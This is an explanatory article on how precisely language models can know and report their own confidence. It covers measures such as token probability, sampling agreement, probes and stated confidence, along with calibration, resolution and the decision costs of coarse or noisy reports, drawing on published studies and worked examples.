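# How precisely AI systems can know and report their own confidence

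## What it means for a model to have, know and state a confidence

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A chatbot writes its answers by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones, so it helps to have an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. This estimate is the model's confidence. If it is reliable, a user can decide which answers to check, and a developer can build a system that declines some questions or passes them to a person.

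There are several ways to get a figure for a model's confidence, and they often disagree. Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and it correctly answers "1869". The readings below of its confidence in that answer are invented.

| Measure | How to take it | Invented reading |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Look up the probability the model gave to the text "1869" | 58% |
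| Agreement among samples | Put the question 20 times and count the runs that give 1869 | 70% (14 of 20) |
| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and look up the probability of "True" | 83% |
| Probe | Feed the model's internal activations to a small classifier that has learned to predict right answers | 66% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 95% |

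Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. The other four are internal probabilities, which an observer computes from the model's token probabilities, repeated samples or activations.

Researchers began applying most of these methods to language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state a confidence with each answer to arithmetic questions, using its own success rate on each type of question as the label. On one unfamiliar set of questions, the stated confidences had a mean squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.37 for token probability, but token probability did better on another set. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and also trained models to predict,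 before answering, whether they would get a question right. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, and found that asking these models for a number often worked better than counting samples.

### Why the readings differ

Token probability belongs to a string of text. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing can have a low probability even when the model makes the same claim every time. Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.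 The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so a simple change of scale cannot explain the difference.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning avoids the problem of phrasing, but how often the answers agree still depends on a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score x for each token and converts the scores to probabilities in proportion to e^(x/T), where T is the temperature. If a question has two one-token answers that come out 70/30 at a temperature of 1, the same model weights give 84/16 at 0.5 and 60/40 at 2. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice.

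Measuring a model's confidence by sampling assumes that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) calls this assumption sampling faithfulness and notes that work based on sampling usually leaves it unstated. The assumption can fail. For example, a model that is perfectly reliable about primes could name a different one every time someone asks for a prime below 208.

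A probe's reading depends on what the probe was trained to predict. Researchers often train probes on right and wrong answers, but Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained theirs to predict whether a model's samples would disagree, which is a different quantity. A probe can also pick up on the wording of the question. In 9 of 11 of their tests on factual recall, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where their probes worked. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats probe readings as estimates and does not assume that they reveal a single true degree of belief.

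Keeling and Street judged it plausible that models have a single degree of belief, but called the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments) and asked each model for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. They then inferred one hidden number per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weak ones. For the most capable models, the answer to a single request for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

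Ghosh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, with a correlation of just 0.086 between raw stated confidence and probe readings. But their models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the two results may well be compatible. The two studies also compared different things. Smolin and Wilder predicted outputs from other outputs, and a model could be consistent in everything it writes while its activations contain further information that never appears in its output.

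A strong model can reasonably be said to *have* a confidence, in the sense that one number accounts for much of what it does. Whether the model *knows* that number is a harder question. To know it, the model would need privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own state that an outside observer with the same text would lack. A model can state a sensible figure without this access, for instance by recognising that questions about obscure canals are hard.

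### Three relations

A model's internal probability or stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy. The stated confidence is faithful if it matches the internal probability, whether or not either is calibrated.

A report can be calibrated without being faithful. The hypothetical model below answers 400 questions, 100 in each of four groups.

| Group | Internal probability | Stated confidence | Right answers |
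|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 90 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50 |
| C | 70% | 50% | 70 |
| D | 30% | 50% | 30 |

The model states 70% on the 200 questions in group B and gets 140 right. It states 50% on the 200 in group C and gets 100 right. An auditor who compared these statements with the outcomes would find no fault. Yet each stated confidence is 20 points away from the model's internal probability, and the statements rank group B above group C when the internal probabilities rank C above B.

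A model can also be faithful and badly calibrated. If its internal probability is 95%, it states 95%, and it is right 60% of the time, then it has reported its confidence accurately but is overconfident. Improving only the report would not fix the overconfidence.

The distinction matters for honesty because, as Lin and colleagues observed, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that real models represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. It reports that the direction in a model's activations that tracks accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that tracks its stated confidence.

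Faithfulness needs its own measure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures it as 1 minus the average distance between how decisive each sentence of a response sounds and the model's internal confidence in that sentence. This formula gives 0.80 for the numbers in the table. It also gives 0.80 for a model that states 60% for everything, so the raw score should be reported with a baseline.

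### Calibration, discrimination and resolution

A model's confidence figures are calibrated if, at every confidence level, the fraction of answers that are right equals that level. For example, 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right.

Real data never fit exactly, so researchers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

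ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 0.15 and 0. The first group makes up 0.6 of all the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. In the four-group table, the internal probability scores 0.76 and the stated confidence scores 0.60, although both have an ECE of zero.

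Resolution is the number of levels of confidence that a report distinguishes in practice. The model in the table has a resolution of two. (Weather forecasters use the same word for a component of a forecast's score, which is closer to discrimination.)

A model that says "80" every time and is right on 80% of questions has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its resolution is one. Someone with time to check a fifth of its answers would do just as well picking them at random as using its stated confidence. Tian and colleagues noted a version of this in a footnote, and Matta and colleagues use it to argue that calibration is not enough. They add that calibration holds only for a particular mix of questions. If the model is right on 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half, "80" is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones, and the model becomes overconfident overall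 when users send mostly hard questions.

Two confidence measures can also rank answers equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with a forecasting model's stated confidence. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time.

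### Bias, noise and coarseness

At the high end, that forecaster's numbers are biased, meaning they are consistently too high. A stated confidence can also be noisy, moving up and down for reasons unrelated to the chance of being right, or coarse, with too few levels to separate cases that differ. If the right figures for three questions are 62%, 70% and 78%, a biased model might state 77%, 85% and 93%. A noisy model might state 75%, 58% and 80% today and different numbers tomorrow, and a coarse one might state 70% for all three.

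*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The bias varied with difficulty. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. On easy tasks, the models tended to be underconfident.

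Stated confidence is noisy partly because the number is a random draw, so asking again may produce a different one. The wording of the request adds more noise. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule. The correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Coarseness probably explains part of this result, since seven out of eight numerical replies were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, likewise found that untrained reports clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

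The usual remedy is recalibration. If past answers given at 95% confidence were right 75% of the time, one reads every later 95 as 75. This corrects bias, at least on a similar mix of questions. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the overconfidence of one chatbot's token probabilities by changing a single temperature setting. But the correction depends only on the stated number, so it can't recover differences lost to coarse reporting. Two cases that both came out as 70 will both get the same new figure. It also treats a 75 that the evidence supports the same as a 75 that came up by chance. At best, it can discount noisy figures by pulling them all towards the average.

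The results of Ghosh and colleagues seem to be an example of this. On 842 questions, with an overall accuracy of 28%, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, half that of agreement among samples. But it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well, by the measure forecasters use. In nine of the ten test settings, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 50%.

Separation matters once a system acts on confidence. Such a system answers when confidence is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it may abstain (decline to answer) or defer (pass the case to a person or another system). Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk values, called an operating point.

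In the four-group table, a 60% threshold on stated confidence keeps groups A and B, giving 50% coverage and 30% risk. The same threshold on the internal probability keeps groups A and C, giving the same coverage but 20% risk. Other thresholds on the internal probability give 25% or 75% coverage. Stated confidence has only two levels, so no threshold on it gives either of these coverages, and an office with time to review a quarter of the cases could not use it to choose which quarter.

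## What rounding and noise cost in theory

The harm from a coarse or noisy confidence report depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a scoring rule can quantify this difference. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for testing language models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gets its best score by guessing whenever it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

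Their remedy is to take points off for errors and to tell the model the penalty as part of the question. For a threshold t, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. Penalties like this long predate language models. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970, and the American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers.

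By the same formula, a model that abstains when p is above t, or answers when p is below t, loses the distance between p and t, divided by 1 − t. With a threshold of 75%, abstaining on a question with a 77% chance of success loses 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 points, while abstaining on one with a 95% chance loses 0.8 points. Rounding causes wrong decisions in cases close to the threshold, where the model loses little.

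### The cost of coarse levels

Suppose a model knows its chance of being right exactly but reports it in bins of width w. The reader then has to treat all the cases in a bin alike. This can do harm only in the bin that contains the threshold t, because the cases in any other bin are all on the same side of t.

Say that t is in the middle of its bin, and let f be the density of cases there, meaning the share of all cases per unit of probability. (If cases are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, f is 1, and each percentage point contains 1% of them.) If the system abstains on the whole bin, it makes the wrong decision on the upper half. Writing x for the distance above t, the average loss per question is

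f/(1 − t) × ∫ x dx, from x = 0 to x = w/2, which comes to f·w²/(8(1 − t))

Answering every case in the bin loses the same amount, because the lower half mirrors the upper half. The width is squared because halving it halves both the number of misjudged cases and their average distance from the threshold.

With bins five percentage points wide, cases spread evenly and a threshold of 75%, the loss from rounding is 0.0025/(8 × 0.25) = 0.00125 points per question. This is 1% of the 0.125 points per question that a model would average if it made every decision correctly.

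The result is very different near certainty. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 questions are spread evenly between 95% and 100%, and that the threshold is 97.5%, where an error loses 39 points. The upper 300 have an average chance of success of 98.75%, so answering them should earn about 296.25 points for right answers and lose 3.75 × 39 = 146.25 for wrong ones, a gain of 150. The lower 300 average 96.25%, and answering them should lose 150. If the report puts all 600 in one bin, the model can only answer them all or abstain on them all. Its expected total is zero either way, so it loses the entire 150 points it could have earned. The formula gives the same loss. With f = 0.6/0.05 = 12, it is 12 × 0.0025/(8 × 0.025) = 0.15 points a question.

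| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Density f | Best possible average score | Loss from a five-point bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.00125 (1%) |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 (6%) |
| 97.5% | 39 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.15 (100%) |

The loss in the last row is 120 times the loss in the first. A factor of 12 comes from cases being concentrated near the top, and a factor of 10 comes from dividing by 1 − t.

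The second factor depends on the scoring units, but the percentages in the table do not. Kalai and colleagues show that their rule is equivalent to one that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. The best decisions are the same, but a bad decision then loses only the distance between p and t, not that distance divided by 1 − t. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the penalty version and removes the factor afterwards to compare decisions made under different penalties. If the density is constant from the threshold up to 100%, the share of the possible gain lost to rounding is (w/(2(1 − t)))², whatever the density is. This share depends on the width of the bin relative to the distance between the threshold and certainty. Keeping the loss to 1% requires bins no wider than five points at a threshold of 75%, and no wider than half a point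 at 97.5%.

These figures are for the worst position of the threshold. If t lies on the boundary between two bins, rounding causes no loss. Averaged over all positions within a bin, the loss is a third of the worst case, or f·w²/(24(1 − t)). For a single fixed threshold, a report with only two levels is therefore enough, if the levels divide at exactly that threshold. When the question states the penalty, the model can make this comparison itself without reporting a number for its confidence, though whether models really adjust to the penalty is an empirical question. Finer levels are useful when someone sets the threshold after the model has reported its confidence, or when several users with different thresholds read the same report.

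Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, analyzed a more general version of this problem. In one of their examples, a referee must decide whether a player committed a foul, using a noisy view of the play and the player's record. The referee can't remember an exact foul rate for every player, so he sorts them into K categories. When K is large and the categories are well chosen, the loss from sorting is proportional to 1/K², so doubling the number of categories cuts the loss to about a quarter. The best scheme puts more categories around foul rates that many players share and where an error in the rate does more damage. For a confidence report with many demanding users, that would mean narrow levels near 100%.

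They also prove that adding a category never makes the best scheme worse, but it can make other schemes worse. With a threshold of 50%, two equal bins lose nothing because they divide at the threshold. Three equal bins put the threshold in the middle of a bin and lose about 0.03 points a question if cases are spread evenly. The number of levels in a report is therefore a poor guide to its value unless one also knows where the levels are.

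### The cost of noise

Now suppose the report has unlimited levels but is noisy, so that the stated figure is p plus a random error e that averages zero. If the error on some occasion is +4 points, the system wrongly answers the cases that are up to 4 points below the threshold. There are f·e of these cases, and on average they are e/2 away from the threshold, so the loss is f·e²/(2(1 − t)). An error of −4 points costs the same on the other side. Averaging over all the errors replaces e² with its mean, which is the square of the standard deviation s:

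average loss ≈ f·s²/(2(1 − t))

The shape of the noise does not matter as long as the density of cases is roughly flat over the range the noise covers. This condition fails near certainty, where the noise can easily be wider than the gap between t and 100%, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points lowers the score as much as a five-point bin in the worst position. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers it 16 times as much. At a threshold of 75% with evenly spread cases, this larger loss is 0.02 score points a question, or 16% of the possible gain. A confidence report that moves by 10 percentage points from one request to the next would gain very little from finer levels.

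The derivation also covers bias, because it still holds if e is the same every time. A constant bias of b points causes a loss of f·b²/(2(1 − t)), and bias and noise together cause a loss of f·(b² + s²)/(2(1 − t)). If the average gap of nine points that Michael and colleagues found were the same in every case, the loss would be about 0.016 points at the 75% threshold, 13 times the loss from five-point rounding.

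Recalibration can remove a constant bias. Averaging n independent reports divides the mean squared error from noise by n, but if a model always rounds 72% to 70%, asking it again won't help. A little noise can make rounding easier to correct. If a model's true figure is 72% and it reports 70% three times out of five and 75% the other two, its average is 72%. Audio engineers deliberately add noise, called dither, to recordings for the same reason. Averaging works only if the reports are centred on the right figure, and nothing guarantees that for a language model.

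### What the standard scores register

Researchers usually grade confidence with a score that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the report is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. When true chances are spread evenly within bins of width w and each report is the midpoint of its bin, the second term averages w²/12.

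Rounding to five-point bins adds 0.0002 to the Brier score. The unavoidable part of the score at p = 75% is 0.1875, so rounding makes the score worse by about a tenth of one percent. This difference would not be visible in a benchmark that reports Brier scores to two decimal places.

The logarithmic score penalizes rounding much more heavily than the Brier score at the extremes. Its penalty is −ln q when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Near the middle of the scale, rounding adds a small penalty that grows with the square of the bin width, as it does under the Brier score. But a single wrong answer reported at 100% makes the total infinite, however good the other reports were. Rounding to the nearest five points can easily cause this, since it turns everything above 97.5% into 100%. About four of the 300 questions in the upper half of the earlier example would turn out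 wrong, which would make the logarithmic score infinite, while rounding would raise the Brier score by only about 0.0002 per question.

The two scores differ because they weight users differently. Suppose many users act on the same report, with thresholds t spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If each bad decision loses the distance between p and t, the average loss is exactly half the Brier penalty for misreporting. Under the Brier score, a user with a threshold of 99.9% therefore counts the same as any other, and few users have thresholds that high. The logarithmic score divides each loss by t(1 − t), which gives enormous weight to users at the extremes. Given a report of 100%, all users would answer, including those who would lose a million points for an error. An infinite penalty is reasonable if such users exist, but it would be absurd for a quiz app, where the Brier score is the better guide.

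### Limits on measuring the internal figure

So far we have assumed that the internal probability is known. In practice, anyone comparing a report with it has to measure it first, and that measurement has errors too.

When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share of samples giving an answer and n is the number of repeats. At p = 50%, 21 repeats leave a standard error of 0.11, so a reading of 50% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Even 21 identical answers are compatible with a true share of 87%, since a model that gives the answer that often will produce such a run about once in twenty attempts.

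This sampling error is a kind of noise, so the earlier formula applies. Near the threshold, s² is about t(1 − t)/n, and the loss simplifies to f·t/(2n). With 21 samples, a threshold of 75% and evenly spread cases, the loss is 0.018 points per question, about 14 times the loss from rounding an exact figure to five-point bins. Reducing the sampling loss to the same level as the rounding loss would take 300 samples per question. A developer who replaces a coarse stated confidence with a count of 21 samples may therefore get a worse signal, if the coarse figure is otherwise accurate.

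Checking a confidence level against the truth requires questions with known answers. Confirming 99% accuracy to within half a percentage point, with the usual 95% statistical confidence, takes about 1,500 of them (0.99 × 0.01 × (1.96/0.005)² = 1,521), all of which the model must have answered at the confidence level being tested. If it gives only a tenth of its answers at that level, the test needs about 15,000 questions. Half a point matters because an accuracy of 98.5% means three times as many errors as 99.5%. The levels that demanding users need to be most finely spaced therefore also take many questions with known answers to verify.

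Reading the token probabilities directly avoids sampling error, but rounding still limits precision. Many systems store the model's raw token scores, called logits, in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If two possible answers have logits in this range, the difference between them must be a multiple of 0.125, so the leading answer's probability can only be 50%, 53%, 56% and so on.

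*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed how to detect the format of a model's logits from its outputs. Some companies let customers see the logarithms of the token probabilities. These equal the logits minus a shared constant, so one can search for a constant that, when added back, makes every value a number that BF16 or another format can represent. Twenty values from one reply are usually enough. The paper found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used the 32-bit format FP32, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. In FP32 the gap between neighbouring numbers in the same range is about two millionths, too small to matter here. These models are now old, and the leading companies have stopped releasing log-probabilities for their newest ones, so those models' formats are harder to establish.

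For most purposes the BF16 limit is harmless. A gap of three points around a 50% threshold loses at most about 0.0002 points a question when cases are evenly spread. The gaps also shrink towards certainty, because equal steps in the logits produce smaller steps in probability. Around 99%, neighbouring values are only about 0.1 points apart. This spacing suits high thresholds much better than multiples of five do. Stating "95%" or "100%" discards distinctions that a model's logits could carry even in BF16, though the logits may not carry useful ones in practice.

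### A comparison with human forecasters

The formulas assume that the fine detail in a probability is real information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in people's forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. A typical question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a bin and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They also analyzed the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants each year, separately.

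| Levels after rounding | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7, narrower at both ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| 7 equal | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 equal | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| 2 equal | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The percentage increases for superforecasters are so large partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 98% for something that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 75% raises this to 0.0625. The median increases were smaller, at 10.2% for seven equal bins and 141.7% for two, but rounding still clearly removed real information from the best forecasters' predictions.

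As the theory predicts, rounding also did the most damage to forecasts near 0% and 100%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' predictions to seven equal bins, the scores of forecasts near 50% became 1.8% worse on average, compared with 85.8% for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins. The first two rows of the table show the same pattern. Both schemes have seven levels, but the first, which the US Director of National Intelligence recommends to analysts, has narrow categories at the ends. It worsened superforecasters' scores about a seventh as much as the second.

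For the forecasters as a whole, however, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%. By the logarithmic score, the improvement was 7.5%. (To calculate that score, the researchers first had to change every 0% and 100% forecast, 19% of the total, to 1% and 99%.) Rounding probably helped because many people were overconfident at the extremes, and it pulled their forecasts towards the middle. The rule that rounding worsens scores doesn't hold here because its derivation assumed that the figure before rounding was correct. If that figure is biased, a coarser one can be closer to the truth.

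The study also estimated how many levels each person could use, by finding the smallest number of equal bins at which rounding did no statistically detectable harm. Superforecasters averaged 11.3, or bins about nine percentage points wide. This is probably an underestimate, since small losses are hard to detect and people who had answered more questions tended to get higher estimates. Participants had also done some rounding themselves, as about three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five.

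Only measurements of real language models can show how wide their bins are, how much their reports vary, and how many of their cases fall near the top of the scale, because the algebra doesn't determine these quantities. If a model's reports are noisy by 10 points, rounding them to five-point levels matters little. If the reports are steady and most cases are above 95%, the same rounding could make them worthless to a careful user.

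## How many confidence levels models actually use

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 levels, but language models use very few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) put 3,136 questions to six models and asked for a whole-number confidence with each answer. The questions came from three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For every model, three values made up at least 78% of the reports.

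| Model | Commonest report | Its share of reports | Share of the top three | Different values used | Accuracy at the commonest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% |

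Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed complete certainty about two-thirds of its answers, and a fifth of those answers were wrong.

The count of different values overstates a model's resolution, because a value used once counts as much as one used a thousand times. Entropy accounts for how often each value appears. It equals log₂ n bits when n values are used equally often, so an even spread over all 101 values would give 6.66 bits. Dai and Wang report entropies from 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.88 bits for Llama 4 Maverick, roughly what a model would get by using two to four values equally often.

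These entropy figures can't be quite right. About 68% of Gemini's reports are its most common value, 24% are the next two values, and 8% are all the others. Even if each of those groups were a single value, the entropy would be 1.16 bits, so the true figure must be higher than 0.95. The paper's accuracy figures are also strangely regular. For all six models, accuracy at the most common reported value is exactly four points lower on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points lower again on TruthfulQA. The precise numbers deserve some caution, but there is little doubt about the clustering itself, since other researchers have found it with different models and tasks.

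### Round numbers on unusual scales

Between 89% and 97% of the confidence reports on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, which make up 21% of the available numbers. Dai and Wang tried twelve other scales to see whether this pattern depends on the scale.

One scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence. On this scale, 80 meant halfway between no confidence and certainty, but the models stayed near the top. The middle 90% of their reports covered only 3% to 7% of the range, or about one to three points. Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 instead made little difference.

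Irregular ranges weakened the models' tendency to report round numbers but did not remove it. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible reports are multiples of five, yet these made up 58% to 68% of the models' reports. Between 9% and 21% of reports were clearly outside the range, and some of these may also have been multiples of five. On a scale from 0 to 73, up to 83% of reports were multiples of five.

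The preference for round numbers already appears in the token probabilities, before the model picks a number. Dai and Wang examined the likeliest tokens at the point where two open models write their confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92% of these tokens' total probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B. On a 0–20 scale, the shares fell to 67% and 70%. Dai and Wang attribute this to round numbers being common in training text. That is plausible, but a model that had learned to round when unsure would show the same pattern. Friedman and colleagues found that people also round their forecasts.

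### Is 0 to 20 the best scale?

Dai and Wang recommend asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people tell signals from noise. They rescale the reports to run from 0 to 1, choose a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95, and find the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above it. They then convert both shares to z-scores (positions on a normal curve, in standard deviations) and take the difference. Dividing this difference by a measure of task performance gives an efficiency ratio, where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers.

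The ratio peaked at 0–20. But the cut leaves very different numbers of levels above it on each scale.

| Scale | Average efficiency, seven models | Levels above 0.9 | Levels above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 2 | 1 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 5 | 3 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 10 | 5 |

On the two coarsest scales, 0–5 and 0–10, only the top value passes either cutoff. A model that would have reported 95 out of 100 has to choose between 9 and 10 out of 10, so its answer falls either below both cutoffs or above both. This could easily account for much of these two scales' poor results.

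The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is less clear. If a model used only multiples of five on the longer scale, each report would have an exact counterpart on the shorter one (95 would become 19), and the cuts would divide the answers in the same way. Since most reports on 0–100 are multiples of five, the number of levels above the cut can't by itself explain the gain. The model's choice of level changes between the scales. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 spread its reports much more widely on the 0–20 scale. The wider spread may carry more information, or it may only move answers across the cut.

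Moving answers across the cut can change the score even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose that 50% of a model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones are above a cut. The difference in z-scores is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. If a lower cut has 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones above it, the difference is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. The same set of confidence reports could produce both figures. The gap between them, 0.25, is about twice the largest gain in meta-d′ that any model made by switching to the 0–20 scale (0.12). AUROC doesn't depend on a cut, so it could show whether the ranking improved, but the paper gives it only for the 0–100 scale. Dai and Wang found the same gain at three sampling temperatures and with two other prompts, but they used the same measure each time, so these checks don't rule out an effect of the cut.

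Calibration was also better on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on how the answers were binned. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.082 on 0–100 to 0.054 on 0–20. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama 4 Maverick's improvement shrank from 0.033 with equal-width bins to 0.003 with equal-count bins.

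Two other studies give little support to shorter scales in general. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared 0–9 with 0–100 on two models and found almost identical performance when the models could reject their least confident answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave models probability problems with known answers and found that smaller response scales increased the error. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a coarse scale cannot exactly express an answer such as 8.33%. The problems also asked for the probability of events, not for the model's confidence in its own answers. A 0–20 scale is easy to try and may help a little, but the evidence for it is weak.

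### Few levels mean few thresholds

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) examines how clustered confidence scores affect a system that accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a person. If the scores take V different values, moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring values changes no decisions. The system therefore has at most V different policies, each with one operating point, apart from rejecting everything.

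Dai and Wang's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro show how using few confidence levels can limit the choice of threshold. The strictest useful threshold accepts only answers with a reported confidence of 100, but that includes 68% of all answers, and 21% of those are wrong. Someone who wanted to automate only the safest third of cases could not set a threshold to select them. Picking half of the 100s at random would reduce coverage to 34%, but the expected error rate would still be 21%.

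Sun and colleagues counted the confidence levels in 25 model-dataset pairs, drawn from nine models, mostly small or older, and three sets of yes-or-no questions. The median number of levels was 6, with a range from 1 to 13, and the median share of answers at the most common level was 58%. GPT-5-nano gave practically the same confidence every time. Under the earlier loss formulas, two levels are enough for a single fixed threshold that falls between them, but an operator who wants to adjust the error rate needs more.

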